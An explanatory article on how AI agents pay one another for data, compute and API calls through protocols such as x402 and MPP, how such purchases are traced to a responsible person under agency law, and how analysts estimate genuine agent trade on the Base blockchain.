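# AI agents that buy compute, data and API calls from one another, and how their purchases are traced to a responsible person

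## What a chain of machine purchases is and who answers for it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and uses other software to do so. Some agents can now buy computing time, data and the output of other AI models as they work. The seller may itself be an agent that buys inputs to fill the order, so one person's request can set off a chain of purchases that no person approved individually. To find out who answers for a purchase, an investigator has to establish whose authority and money the agent used, and what that person or firm owes others if the purchase goes wrong.

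Cloud and payment companies opened services for this trade in 2026. In May, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a preview of one in *Agents that transact* (2026). Developers connect a source of funds and set a spending limit for each session, and their agents then pay for data, web content and the services of other agents. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched its own service and illustrated it with a florist who tells an agent to build a web shop within a set budget. From that one request, the agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from several providers.

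### Why an agent buys in the middle of a task

Most of what an agent buys reaches it through API calls. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program can request something from another over a network, and an API call is one such request, such as looking up a company or running a model on a piece of text. The established way to pay for calls is through an API key, a secret string of characters that the program attaches to every call. A person gets the key by opening an account with the supplier, entering a card number and accepting the terms. The supplier counts the calls and bills the account. The program may run unattended for months, but a person chose the supplier, saw the price and agreed to pay.

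That arrangement suits needs that somebody can foresee, but an agent often discovers its needs as it works. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, gives the examples of a research agent that needs another dataset and a compliance agent that needs a sanctions check. An agent without an account at the right supplier is stuck, because opening one takes a person. *Machine payments*, the payment company Stripe's guide for developers, lists creating an account, choosing a subscription and entering payment details as the steps that block an agent. *Agentic payments*, a page about MPP, a payment standard that Stripe co-wrote, says the agent must then either fail or wait for a human to set up credentials. In Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, Preethi CN, who directs the AWS service, describes a third outcome, in which the agent falls back on stale or incomplete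 answers.

All of these descriptions come from companies that sell a solution to the problem they describe. A firm that knows its five suppliers in advance can open an account with each and doesn't need a new product. The case for letting agents pay is strongest when they need suppliers that nobody anticipated before the task began.

An agent can buy from a seller without having an account. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes an exchange in which the seller's server answers a request with a price, the agent pays and repeats the request, and the server returns the goods with a receipt. The agent pays from a wallet, software that holds the secret keys controlling some funds and uses them to sign payments. A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to the *digital signature* entry in the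 glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a signature lets the recipient verify where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, and it keeps the signer from credibly denying it later. The money is often a stablecoin, a digital token on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) whose issuer aims to hold its value at one dollar or another fixed price.

Besides handling billing, the account attached a customer's name to every call. Without it, something else has to link a purchase to a person. In the AWS service, a developer still starts the process by connecting the wallet and setting the limit. But the developer approves only a sum of money, and the software chooses the supplier later.

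### One report for $50

Suppose Dana wants a report and authorises her main agent to spend up to $50 on it. She is the principal, the person or firm that an agent acts for and whose money it spends. The main agent gives $30 to a data agent and $15 to a compute agent and keeps $5. The data and compute agents are sub-agents, because they receive their task and authority from another agent rather than directly from a person.

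The data agent finds a firm that sells company records through a selling agent, and buys 1,000 records at $0.02 each. To produce them, the selling agent spends $0.012 per record on calls to a language model that another company runs. The compute agent rents five hours of computing time at $2.50 an hour.

| Purchase | Buyer | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records at $0.02 | Dana's data agent | $20.00 | Dana's |
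| Model calls at $0.012 per record | The data firm's selling agent | $12.00 | The data firm's |
| 5 hours of computing at $2.50 | Dana's compute agent | $12.50 | Dana's |

The three payments add up to $44.50, but Dana has spent only $32.50. Of her $50, the data agent still holds $10, the compute agent $2.50 and the main agent $5. The data firm paid the $12 for model calls out of its revenue, which leaves it $8 before its other costs. Charging Dana for all the payments that followed from her request would bill her twice for the model calls, because the price of the records already covers them.

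### Where Dana's authority ends

This example contains two kinds of chain. One is a delegation chain, a series of agents that pass on one principal's authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation among AI agents, writes it as C = ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩, where p₀ is the human and each later pᵢ received its authority from pᵢ₋₁. The paper calls every member a principal, including software, but here the word means only the person or firm whose money is at stake. Dana heads two delegation chains: ⟨Dana, main agent, data agent⟩ and ⟨Dana, main agent, compute agent⟩.

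The selling agent belongs to neither. The data agent paid it $20 but gave it no authority. Its authority to spend $12 on model calls comes from the data firm, which heads its own delegation chain. A supply chain connects the two firms. It is a series of sellers, each of which buys its inputs on its own principal's account.

Courts drew this line long before software agents existed. The Supreme Court of Montana's *Farmers Elevator Company of Reserve v. E.L. Pheister* (1969) concerned two men, Dockter and Pheister, whose company bought barley from grain elevators and delivered it to a cattle feed lot in Nebraska. The company failed in 1965, owing the elevators for barley that the feed lot's owner, the Kern County Land Company, had already paid for. The elevators sued Kern County, arguing that Dockter and Pheister had been buying as its agents and that it was their undisclosed principal.

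The court quoted a test from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Under the test, a person is more likely to be a supplier than an agent if he receives a fixed price whatever he paid for the goods, acts in his own name and takes title to them, and has an independent business in similar goods. The fixed price is the most important factor. The jury had found no agency, and the court let the verdict stand. The evidence on price was mixed because the parties had replaced their written contracts with higher-priced oral ones when the price of barley rose, and the court left that question to the jury. Kern County's right to set the quality of the barley and the manner of delivery was not enough to make the sellers its agents.

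The data firm passes the same test easily if it also sells to other customers. It gets $0.02 a record whatever the model calls cost. If the calls rose to $0.025 a record, the firm would lose $5 on the order and Dana would lose nothing. It also doesn't matter that the data agent specified which fields the records must contain. But if the firm had agreed to buy model calls for Dana at cost and charge a fee, it would be acting primarily for her benefit, and the $12 purchase would be hers. Some arrangements fall between these two and are harder to classify. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, mentions newer "up-to" pricing, in which the buyer approves a ceiling and the final charge depends on use. A price that follows the seller's costs weakens the most important of the three signs, though the other two may still decide the matter.

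*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, found no protocol that can prove cryptographically which human authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop of a delegation chain. Dana's chains have two hops. If the data agent hired another agent to clean the records, that would be a third hop, and the survey's finding would apply. The selling agent is not a third hop. Dana did not authorise the $12 of model calls, so no protocol could prove that she did, and an auditor who looks for her signature on them is looking in the wrong chain.

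A requirement that every purchase lead "back to a human" is therefore ambiguous. Gong writes that demand from software is still ultimately attributable to a human or institution. For the model calls, there are two candidates: Dana, whose order caused them, and somebody at the data firm, who authorised them. The computing company and the model company also have principals, who answer for what they deliver and for whatever they bought to deliver it.

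### From authentication to liability

Five words describe the link between a purchase and a person, and each can apply when the next does not. People who write about agents often use them interchangeably.

Authentication establishes that a message comes from the holder of a particular key or account. Authorisation is the principal's permission for the act, given directly or passed down. Suppose the main agent allots the data agent $30, but the data agent's wallet can reach more, and it orders 2,000 records for $40. The signature is genuine, so the purchase is authenticated and the seller has no reason to object, but it is unauthorised because it exceeds the allotment. A purchase within the budget can also be unauthorised. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a later edition of the work that the Montana court used, an agent has actual authority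 when it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act as it does. Twenty dollars' worth of records about the wrong country would fit the budget, but Dana plainly did not want them.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct who authorised, chose and made a purchase. Suppose the compute agent rents its five hours, well within its $15, but the log contains only the agent's wallet address and the amount. The rental is authorised, but nobody can trace it to Dana from the log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in a log that shows one agent's API call but omits the agent that started the task. The paper proposes two measures: the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, and how far back the auditor can trace actions on average. If Dana's log held the whole chain for the purchase of the records but only the last link for the rental, the first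 measure would be one half.

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a purchase and face consequences for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's study of European Union institutions, describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A perfect log might show that the data agent bought records for $0.02 when another seller offered the same records for $0.01. That trace ends at software, which cannot owe anyone an explanation. The purchase is traceable, but no one is accountable for it unless Dana or the company that supplied the agent has taken on the duty to explain such choices.

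Security engineers often use "accountability" to mean only traceability. Several of the definitions NIST collects for the term require only that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity, though others refer to individuals who are answerable for loss or misuse. A product advertised as offering "accountable" payments may therefore provide only a signed log.

Liability is the legal duty to bear a loss. An employee of the data firm set up the selling agent and gave it a budget for model calls. If the agent overspends, her managers can demand an explanation and take the job away from her. She is accountable to them, but the firm is liable for the model company's bill because its agent made the purchase.

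Under the Restatement's rule for chains of human agents, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. But the Restatement defines both of them as persons. Dana's main agent "appointed" the data agent in the technical sense, but software can't carry that responsibility, so it has to rest with some person or firm.

### Four stages of one payment

Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's payment into four stages: discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. Their survey covers blockchain systems, but the stages describe a card payment about as well. The $20 order for records goes through all four.

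During discovery, the data agent finds the seller's listing and forms a payment intent, a structured statement of what it will pay for. The intent gives the quantity (1,000 records), the price ($20), the seller and the order number. Because the listing comes from outside the agent's system, it may be counterfeit, in which case the intent names the wrong seller but is correct in every other field.

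In authorisation, the system checks the intent against the rules that bind the agent. The $20 order passes because the rule forbids only payments above $30. Zhang and colleagues object that such rules judge each payment separately, so a series of permitted purchases can exceed what the principal intended. Two $20 orders, for example, would both pass. The objection is too broad as stated, because a wallet that keeps a running total would stop the second order, and the survey lists cumulative limits among existing designs. It is stronger where several agents divide the spending among separate wallets and each stays within its own limit.

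Execution moves the money and produces a signal that the work can continue. The transfer that completes the payment is called settlement. In most designs, the signal confirms only the transfer. If the seller takes $20 and delivers 600 records, the payment has succeeded even if the buyer ordered more.

Accounting links a payment to the intent behind it and to what was delivered. The survey finds that records are least complete at this stage. A blockchain entry shows that a transfer took place, but not why, or which part of the chain from user to agent to service was responsible.

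Each payment goes through the four stages separately, and Dana's report involved at least three payments. The $12 payment for model calls went through its own discovery and authorisation under the data firm's rules, and was recorded in the firm's books. Dana's records end with a receipt for $20, and the firm's records for the order start with that sale. An auditor needs both sets to follow the money from Dana to the model company, but Dana's purchase gave her no right to see the firm's records. On a public blockchain, anyone might be able to look up both transfers, but the ledger doesn't necessarily link the $12 to the $20.

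## How an agent pays for a request

Programs on the web exchange messages through HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. Every HTTP reply contains a status code, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. HTTP has long reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", but nobody standardised it for common use (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026, *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme*). Two recent protocols define how to use it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025, and *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) presented a revised version that December. Stripe and Tempo, a company with its own payments blockchain, wrote the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP).

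Both protocols standardise how buyer and seller communicate about payment and leave the transfer of money to another system. Circle, which runs services for x402 payments in the stablecoin USDC, calls x402 a negotiation protocol, meaning that it fixes how a seller asks for money and how a buyer proves payment.

### One record for $0.02

Dana's data agent could pay for its 1,000 records in a single $20 transfer. If the data firm sells one record per request, the agent can instead pay $0.02 as it fetches each record, and stop after three if they are bad. Each of these purchases takes eight steps. The flow comes from Coinbase's developer page for the project, *x402*, and the message formats come from the *x402 Specification v2*.

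1. The data agent sends an ordinary HTTP request for a record.
2. The data firm's server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, the wallet address to pay and a time limit, for example 60 seconds. It can list several alternatives.
3. The data agent picks one set of terms, and its wallet signs an authorisation to transfer $0.02 to that address. No money moves yet.
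4. The data agent repeats the request and attaches the signed authorisation.
5. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks an agent's signed payment and submits it for settlement.
6. If the facilitator approves, the server produces the record. If not, the server sends another 402 reply.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, waits for confirmation and reports the result.
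8. The server sends the record, together with a receipt for the payment.

In step 5, the facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the time limit hasn't passed and that the payment matches the seller's terms. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through. These checks protect the seller. The facilitator can't check whether Dana wants the record or whether the purchase exceeds the data agent's allotment, and the only spending limit it can check is the wallet's balance.

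The signed payment is a bearer authorisation, so anyone who holds it can submit it. A facilitator therefore needs no access to the data agent's wallet. The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't raise one or change the other. The seller depends on the facilitator more than the buyer does, because a careless one could approve a worthless payment or fail to submit a good one. API Evangelist's *x402*, a guide to the protocol, calls the facilitator the protocol's most consequential design decision, because adopting x402 means trusting a new intermediary. A seller can also check and settle payments itself, but using a facilitator spares it from running blockchain software and holding the tokens that pay network fees.

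The order of steps 6 and 7 determines whether the seller or the buyer takes a small risk. If the data agent's wallet empties while the server is producing the record, settlement fails. The data firm can withhold the record, but it has already spent $0.012 on model calls. A seller that settles first avoids this loss, but the buyer then has to trust it to deliver.

### What the signature covers

The data agent's wallet signs six fields:

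| Field | Meaning | In this purchase |
|---|---|---|
| from | Payer's wallet address | The data agent's wallet |
| to | Payee's wallet address | The data firm's wallet |
| value | Amount in the token's smallest unit | 20000, since USDC counts in millionths of a dollar |
| validAfter | Start of the time window | A moment before the payment |
| validBefore | End of the time window | About a minute later |
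| nonce | Random one-time number | A fresh number for each record |

The token's contract, a program on the blockchain that keeps the balances, rejects any one-time number the payer has already used, so nobody can collect twice on one signature. The signature is also valid for only one token on one blockchain.

None of the six fields names Dana, the main agent, the report or the record. The payer's address is a string of characters that belongs to whoever controls the matching key. If the data agent has its own wallet, Dana's records can connect the address to that agent. If her two sub-agents share a wallet, the address doesn't show which of them placed the order.

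The message around the signature repeats the terms that the agent accepted and can include the web address and a description of the goods, but the signature doesn't cover these parts. With only the signed fields, an auditor can prove that a certain wallet authorised a payment of $0.02 to the data firm's wallet, but not that the money bought a company record. The receipt in step 8 hardly helps, because it gives only the transaction number, the blockchain, whether the payment succeeded and sometimes the payer's address.

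Sellers can add evidence through optional extensions. x402's documentation lists signed offers and receipts, which a buyer could use in an audit or a dispute, and a sign-in that proves control of a wallet. The sign-in does not identify the person responsible for the wallet.

The specification also puts "client-side budget management" and "session handling mechanisms" outside its scope, and it later describes agents' spending controls as specific to each implementation. If the data agent's wallet holds $30, x402 will process 1,500 purchases of $0.02, even if Dana needs only 1,000. The wallet or the software around it has to set the limit, as in the AWS service. Slides from OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) also show the agent's budget and expiry date as a policy around the payment loop. Other standards, such as the Agent Payments Protocol, add a signed statement of what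 a person approved.

### Many small payments from one deposit

A single MPP purchase works much like an x402 purchase. The server replies with code 402 and a challenge, which contains an identifier, a payment method and the details the buyer needs to pay. The agent pays, repeats the request with proof of payment and gets the record. Under the draft by Ryan and colleagues, the server has to tie the identifier to its terms, and the buyer has to return the identifier unchanged. The server can also include a digest, a short fingerprint of the request's contents, so that the payment works only for that request. This links the payment to what was bought more closely than x402's six fields do, but it doesn't show who wanted the purchase.

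An MPP receipt proves only that the seller claims to have delivered, because the seller issues it. The draft also makes the receipt optional. MPP's introductory page therefore overstates what the receipt proves when it describes it as proof of delivery.

Both protocols have a cost problem with tiny payments, because every blockchain transfer incurs a network fee. MPP addresses this with sessions, in which an agent commits a maximum amount once and then makes many small payments against it. MPP's documentation describes the mechanism as a payment channel, which is a deposit on the blockchain that one buyer sets aside for one seller.

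Suppose the data agent deposits $20 for the data firm. It signs a voucher for $0.02 with its first request, $0.04 with its second, and so on up to $20.00 with its thousandth. Each voucher states the total owed so far and replaces the one before it. The agent sends the vouchers directly to the seller's server rather than through the blockchain, and Tempo says checking one takes microseconds. At the end, the server submits only the last voucher to the blockchain. The blockchain processes two transactions, one to open the channel and one to close it, however many vouchers the agent signed.

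If the firm stops after 600 records, its last voucher is worth $12, and the remaining $8 returns to the data agent's wallet. If the agent had paid $20 in advance, it would have needed to ask for the $8 back. In a session, neither side risks much more than the price of one record.

The deposit is a hard cap, a spending limit enforced outside the agent. A seller can collect on a voucher only up to the channel's deposit, according to the documentation of Viem, a programming library for blockchains. But the cap applies to only one channel, so the data agent can still top up the deposit or open a channel with another seller as long as its wallet has money. $20 of its $30 is now reserved for the data firm, and the agent can't spend that on a better offer elsewhere until the channel closes.

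A session saves money only if the agent makes enough requests to the same seller. Each single payment needs one blockchain transaction and a session needs two in total, so if every transaction costs the same, the session is cheaper from the third request on. An agent that makes one request to each of 100 sellers would double its number of transactions by using sessions. The break-even point shifts if channel transactions cost more or less than single payments. MPP has announced a change that cuts the cost of channels on Tempo's blockchain by up to 72%.

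x402 has since gained a similar method. x402's *Batch Settlement* describes a scheme in which a buyer deposits money once, signs cumulative vouchers and lets the seller collect in batches. The core specification still leaves sessions out, so this is an addition that both parties' software must support. Circle offers another variant. The buyer signs a separate authorisation for each request, and Circle collects them and settles the net amounts in bulk, which means it pays the network fee once per batch.

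These savings remove information from the public ledger, so an investigator trying to reconstruct an agent's purchases from the blockchain will find less detail when the agent made many purchases this way. A thousand single x402 payments leave a thousand entries with times and amounts. A session leaves a deposit and a final transfer, and only the buyer's and seller's own files show which records the agent bought and when. With Circle's net settlement, the ledger might not even show a separate sum for Dana's order.

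### Who maintains the two protocols

On 14 July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, announced that Coinbase had handed over ownership of the x402 protocol and that the new x402 Foundation was operational, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, AWS and Stripe. The payments company Block joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026). API Evangelist lists three people on the foundation's technical steering committee, from Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe.

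MPP has less formal backing. Its specification is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, by three people at Tempo and two at Stripe. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no IETF working group has adopted this one, although MPP's website describes the protocol as built on an open IETF specification. Version 01 of the draft is dated 9 September 2026 and expires on 13 March 2027 unless renewed.

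Steve Kaliski of Stripe sits on x402's steering committee and co-wrote the MPP draft. API Evangelist takes this as a sign that the companies closest to the two protocols haven't chosen between them, and advises sellers not to choose yet either. Waiting also has a drawback, because the protocols change. Version 2 of x402 renamed the headers that contain the payment data, so software from 2025 that nobody has updated still uses the old ones.

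### Accounts, cards and Mastercard's service

Agents can also pay by older methods, such as a prepaid API account. Dana signs up with the data firm, deposits $20 and gives her agent a key. The firm deducts $0.02 from the deposit for each record, so individual calls need no separate payment. The firm knows its customer's name and holds her money until she uses it. The weakness is that a person still has to sign up, and Cloudflare writes that agents often give up at that point.

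A virtual card is a substitute card number or token with restrictions on its use. In Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, as Eco describes it, the cardholder sets a spending ceiling, the permitted types of merchant and an expiry date. Mastercard issues a token bound to those rules and checks each purchase against them before approving it. ATXP's *Mastercard Agent Pay* adds that the usual fraud tools and chargebacks still apply. A chargeback is a payment reversal that the buyer requests through the bank that issued the card.

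ATXP argues that cards are nevertheless wrong for most agent payments, because card networks developed around larger and less frequent purchases. ATXP sells an alternative, but published minimums support its claim where payments are tiny. According to Stripe's *MPP*, a seller must charge at least $0.50 for a card payment through Stripe's payment tokens, compared with 0.01 USDC for a stablecoin payment. At that card minimum, Dana's data agent would have to buy at least 25 records at a time. Visa has published a specification for card payments over MPP, so a seller using the protocol doesn't have to use stablecoins.

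Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard launched in June 2026, combines the card network with vouchers. As Mastercard describes it, the agent first finds suppliers and presents a plan with an estimated cost. The principal approves a spending limit and chooses a source of money, such as a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) records the approval. The agent then pays with vouchers, which the suppliers combine and submit for settlement in ordinary money or stablecoins.

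The vouchers resemble those in an MPP session, but the limit covers a whole plan with several suppliers. Dana could approve $50 once for both records and computing, whereas MPP would require a separate deposit for each seller. Mastercard also guarantees settlement, which assures suppliers that they will be paid but doesn't help a buyer who receives bad records. In its launch statement, Mastercard promises payments of fractions of a cent, but it gives no price for the service and doesn't explain how a buyer would reverse a payment.

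Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard built its tool on x402, and in the launch statement Dan Romero of Tempo describes work with Mastercard on compatibility with MPP. The tool therefore doesn't compete directly with the two protocols. In a demonstration Roberts watched, the owner of a snack company gives an agent $400 to cover the advertisements, images, music and script for an advertising campaign.

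| Method | Cost per payment | Reversibility | Who holds the money beforehand | Identity data with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402, single payment | A fraction of a cent | Only if the seller sends a refund | The buyer, in a wallet | Wallet address |
| MPP session | Close to zero per request, plus two network fees | Unused deposit returns; the rest only if the seller refunds it | A payment channel on the blockchain | Wallet address, and a login if the seller wants one |
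| Prepaid API account | None per call; a fee for each deposit | Depends on the supplier's terms | The supplier | Customer account |
| Virtual card | A card fee; $0.50 minimum at Stripe | Chargeback through the bank | The cardholder's bank, or the issuer if it lends the money | Card token that the issuer can match to a cardholder |
| Agent Pay for Machines | No price in the launch statement | No procedure in the launch statement | Depends on the source: card, wallet or credit | Mastercard credential for the agent |

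The last column matters most for finding a responsible person. The data firm can't identify a customer from a wallet address without another source of information, while a prepaid account gives it the customer's name. With a card, the issuer may hold the name, and the seller or an investigator has to ask for it. Identifying the customer is also different from identifying the agent. If both of Dana's sub-agents use the same API key, the supplier knows that Dana is paying but can't tell which of them placed the order. Separate wallets would distinguish the agents but hide Dana's identity. None of these payments automatically includes the delegation chain from Dana through the main agent to the sub-agent that made the purchase.

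Some additions are meant to link an agent to its customer. The MPP draft lets an agent send an ordinary login and a payment in separate headers, so a seller can charge per request and still identify the customer. Search Engine Journal reported that in August 2026 Cloudflare announced an optional handle that merchants can use to identify the account an agent acts for.

### Choosing a method for the records and the computer

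Fees vary between providers, so this comparison uses assumed figures. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Gagan Mac of Circle put the cost of a USDC payment over x402 at "a fraction of a cent", which we take to be $0.002. We assume that a card payment costs the seller $0.30 plus 3%.

At those rates, 1,000 separate x402 payments for the records would cost $2.00 in fees, which is a tenth of the price and a quarter of the $8 the data firm has left after paying for its model calls. A session would cost $0.004 in fees. If the firm sold its records by card in the smallest permitted bundles, the fees on 40 payments of $0.50 would total $12.60, so it would lose money on the order. The fee for one $20 card payment into a prepaid account would be $0.90.

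A session therefore suits the 1,000 calls best when the data agent has just found the seller, because the agent needs no account and can stop at any record. If Dana buys from the firm every week, a prepaid account is also reasonable and leaves clearer evidence of who the customer is. Sending the $20 in a single x402 transfer would cost $0.002, less than either option, but the data agent would have to trust the firm to deliver everything.

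The computing time is one purchase of $12.50, so fees matter less. The fee would be $0.002 with x402 and about $0.68, or roughly 5% of the price, with a card. Paying by card lets Dana request a chargeback if the computer never starts. A virtual card with a $15 limit is therefore the better choice for an unfamiliar supplier, while x402 is the cheaper option for a supplier she trusts.

Cloud companies have begun to accept purchases from agents. Cloudflare describes an arrangement with Stripe in which a person gives an agent a budget, and Stripe sends the cloud provider a payment token so that the agent never handles the card details. New Cloudflare customers can start this way without the usual sign-up steps.

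A session could also work for the rental if the supplier charges by the hour or minute. The compute agent would deposit $12.50 and sign a larger voucher every hour. If it finished after three hours, it would owe $7.50 and get $5 back. A supplier that rents only in fixed blocks of five hours would keep the full $12.50.

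## How much agents buy from one another

Each x402 payment is recorded on a public blockchain, so outsiders can count these purchases without access to anyone's books. In October 2026, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis published a count for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The total was about 138.5 million payments by the end of September, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a total of about 1,500 in mid-2025.

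A transfer between two wallets is a purchase only if different parties control them. Most x402 payments on Base went from a wallet to itself or between wallets funded from the same source.

### A census of 280 days

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. The USDC contract logs an event whenever somebody redeems a signed payment authorisation, but other software uses these authorisations too. The researchers therefore counted an event only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. They found 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million. Counting every such event would have put the value at $772 million.

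Because facilitators submit the payments, the blockchain shows a facilitator's address as the sender. The logged event also contains the signer's address, which the researchers treated as the payer's. They then traced where the wallets got their money. If one source had funded a group of wallets and little else, they treated the group as a cluster. They didn't count exchanges as a common source, because exchanges fund thousands of unrelated customers. They also linked wallets whose addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance.

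This let them sort every payment into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Test | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no cluster | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

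Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27.1 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of one another.

By this method, independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is everything the researchers couldn't prove fictitious, so it includes the internal tier. The lower figure is the part of the unattributed tier that went to sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The range is wide mainly because another $12.6 million of unattributed money went to wallets outside the catalogue, which could belong to private services or be ordinary wallets. The true value could also be below $187,861, because two wallets with no visible link may still have the same owner.

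The catalogue also looks much larger than the trade it supports. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they directed payments to only 811 addresses, because two mass producers had supplied 77% of the listings. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The data firm's one $20 sale to Dana would put it among the 249. Only 11 addresses offered "up-to" pricing, which can blur the line between a supplier and an agent, and together they had earned at most $1,041.

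### Cheap payments and real ones

Anyone with two wallets can inflate the number of payments by sending the same money back and forth between them. The owner keeps the money, and the facilitator usually pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a broader sample of receipts, was $143,000. Some people have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings order services by number of payments and some crypto tokens are marketed on the same figure.

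One cluster did this with little capital. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 at a time, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single collecting address, or hub. The hub received $415,765, of which 98% went back to the funder. The cluster made nearly a quarter of all x402 payments on Base at a net cost of $6,917.

When Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, volume fell sharply. The drop may mean that free payments had inflated the count, but some of the largest groups of wallets also wound down that month, and the researchers can't separate the two causes.

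An internal payment may be legitimate. A company that runs agents for many customers can hold their money in one treasury and fund each agent's wallet from it. If Dana's data agent and the data firm's selling agent both used such a company, her $20 purchase could be counted in the internal tier even though the buyer and seller were independent. Ling and colleagues compare these payments to entries in a payment processor's own books, which nobody would count as new merchants. They make no claim about any operator's intentions.

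Both readings are possible for the cluster around t54, a company that checks sellers for fraud before an agent pays them. The cluster made 29.5 million payments, of which 0.9% went to outsiders. HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of a case study about the product, credits it with more than 20 million transactions initiated by AI agents. Those could be real checks for agents whose wallets t54 funds. But 70% of the cluster's payers made their first payment on the same day, which is rare among real customers.

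The internal tier is also less certain than the fictitious one because shared funding is the only evidence for some of its clusters. If all of those were independent customers, the two tiers together would still make up 72% of payments, down from 85%.

### Why the totals differ

In September 2026, TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, published *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), which found $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains. The total fell to $25.6 million after Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

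So two different methods each discard about half of the value. The 337 wallets that paid a single hub would pass all three of TRM's screens because, unlike the other method, the screens don't trace who funded the buyers.

Two other totals often appear in discussions of agent payments. One is from Visa and the data company Artemis, which counted x402 payments after removing those they identified as tests or wash trades (trades people make with themselves to fake activity). The other is a count of agent payments by the trading firm Keyrock, which the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites.

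| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| TRM Labs, by Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million, or $25.6 million after screening |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | Base | To September 2026 | 138.5 million | – |
| Visa and Artemis | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
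| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | – | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |

Keyrock's value is almost five times Visa's for about the same period. Some of the gap probably comes from the wash trades that Visa and Artemis removed. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, a venture investor in the field, gives three figures for one 30-day period: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million without wash trades.

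Chainalysis must have counted payments more narrowly than Ling and colleagues did, although their totals appear to agree. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments in June, and payments in the first half of 2026 averaged 145,500 a day. At that rate, their count would have passed 150 million by the end of September.

Visa also describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", which its own totals contradict. They work out at about 14 cents.

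Even a perfect count of payments would be a poor measure of trade. Dana's data agent could buy its 1,000 records in one payment or in 1,000, for the same $20. Adding up the value of payments counts some money twice. If all the purchases behind Dana's report went over x402, the payments on the ledger would total $44.50, although she spent only $32.50.

Payment volume has also changed since Ling and colleagues' count ended. BeInCrypto, citing Artemis data, reports that payments fell from about 731,000 a day in December 2025 to 57,000 a day in February 2026. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) reports 8.7 million payments in the week of 17 August, the highest weekly figure of the year. The split into three tiers may not hold for these newer payments.

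### Agents or scripts

An x402 payer doesn't have to be an AI agent. A simple script that fetches a price every hour leaves the same record. Hodge tried two tests on the $25.6 million. The permissive one counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict one also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the total, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

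Dana's data agent would fail both tests, because it pays exactly $0.02 every time. Hodge concedes that the method may miss agents that use one service repeatedly. Fixed prices are normal for API calls, so the method could miss many such agents, and 7.5% isn't a reliable upper limit.

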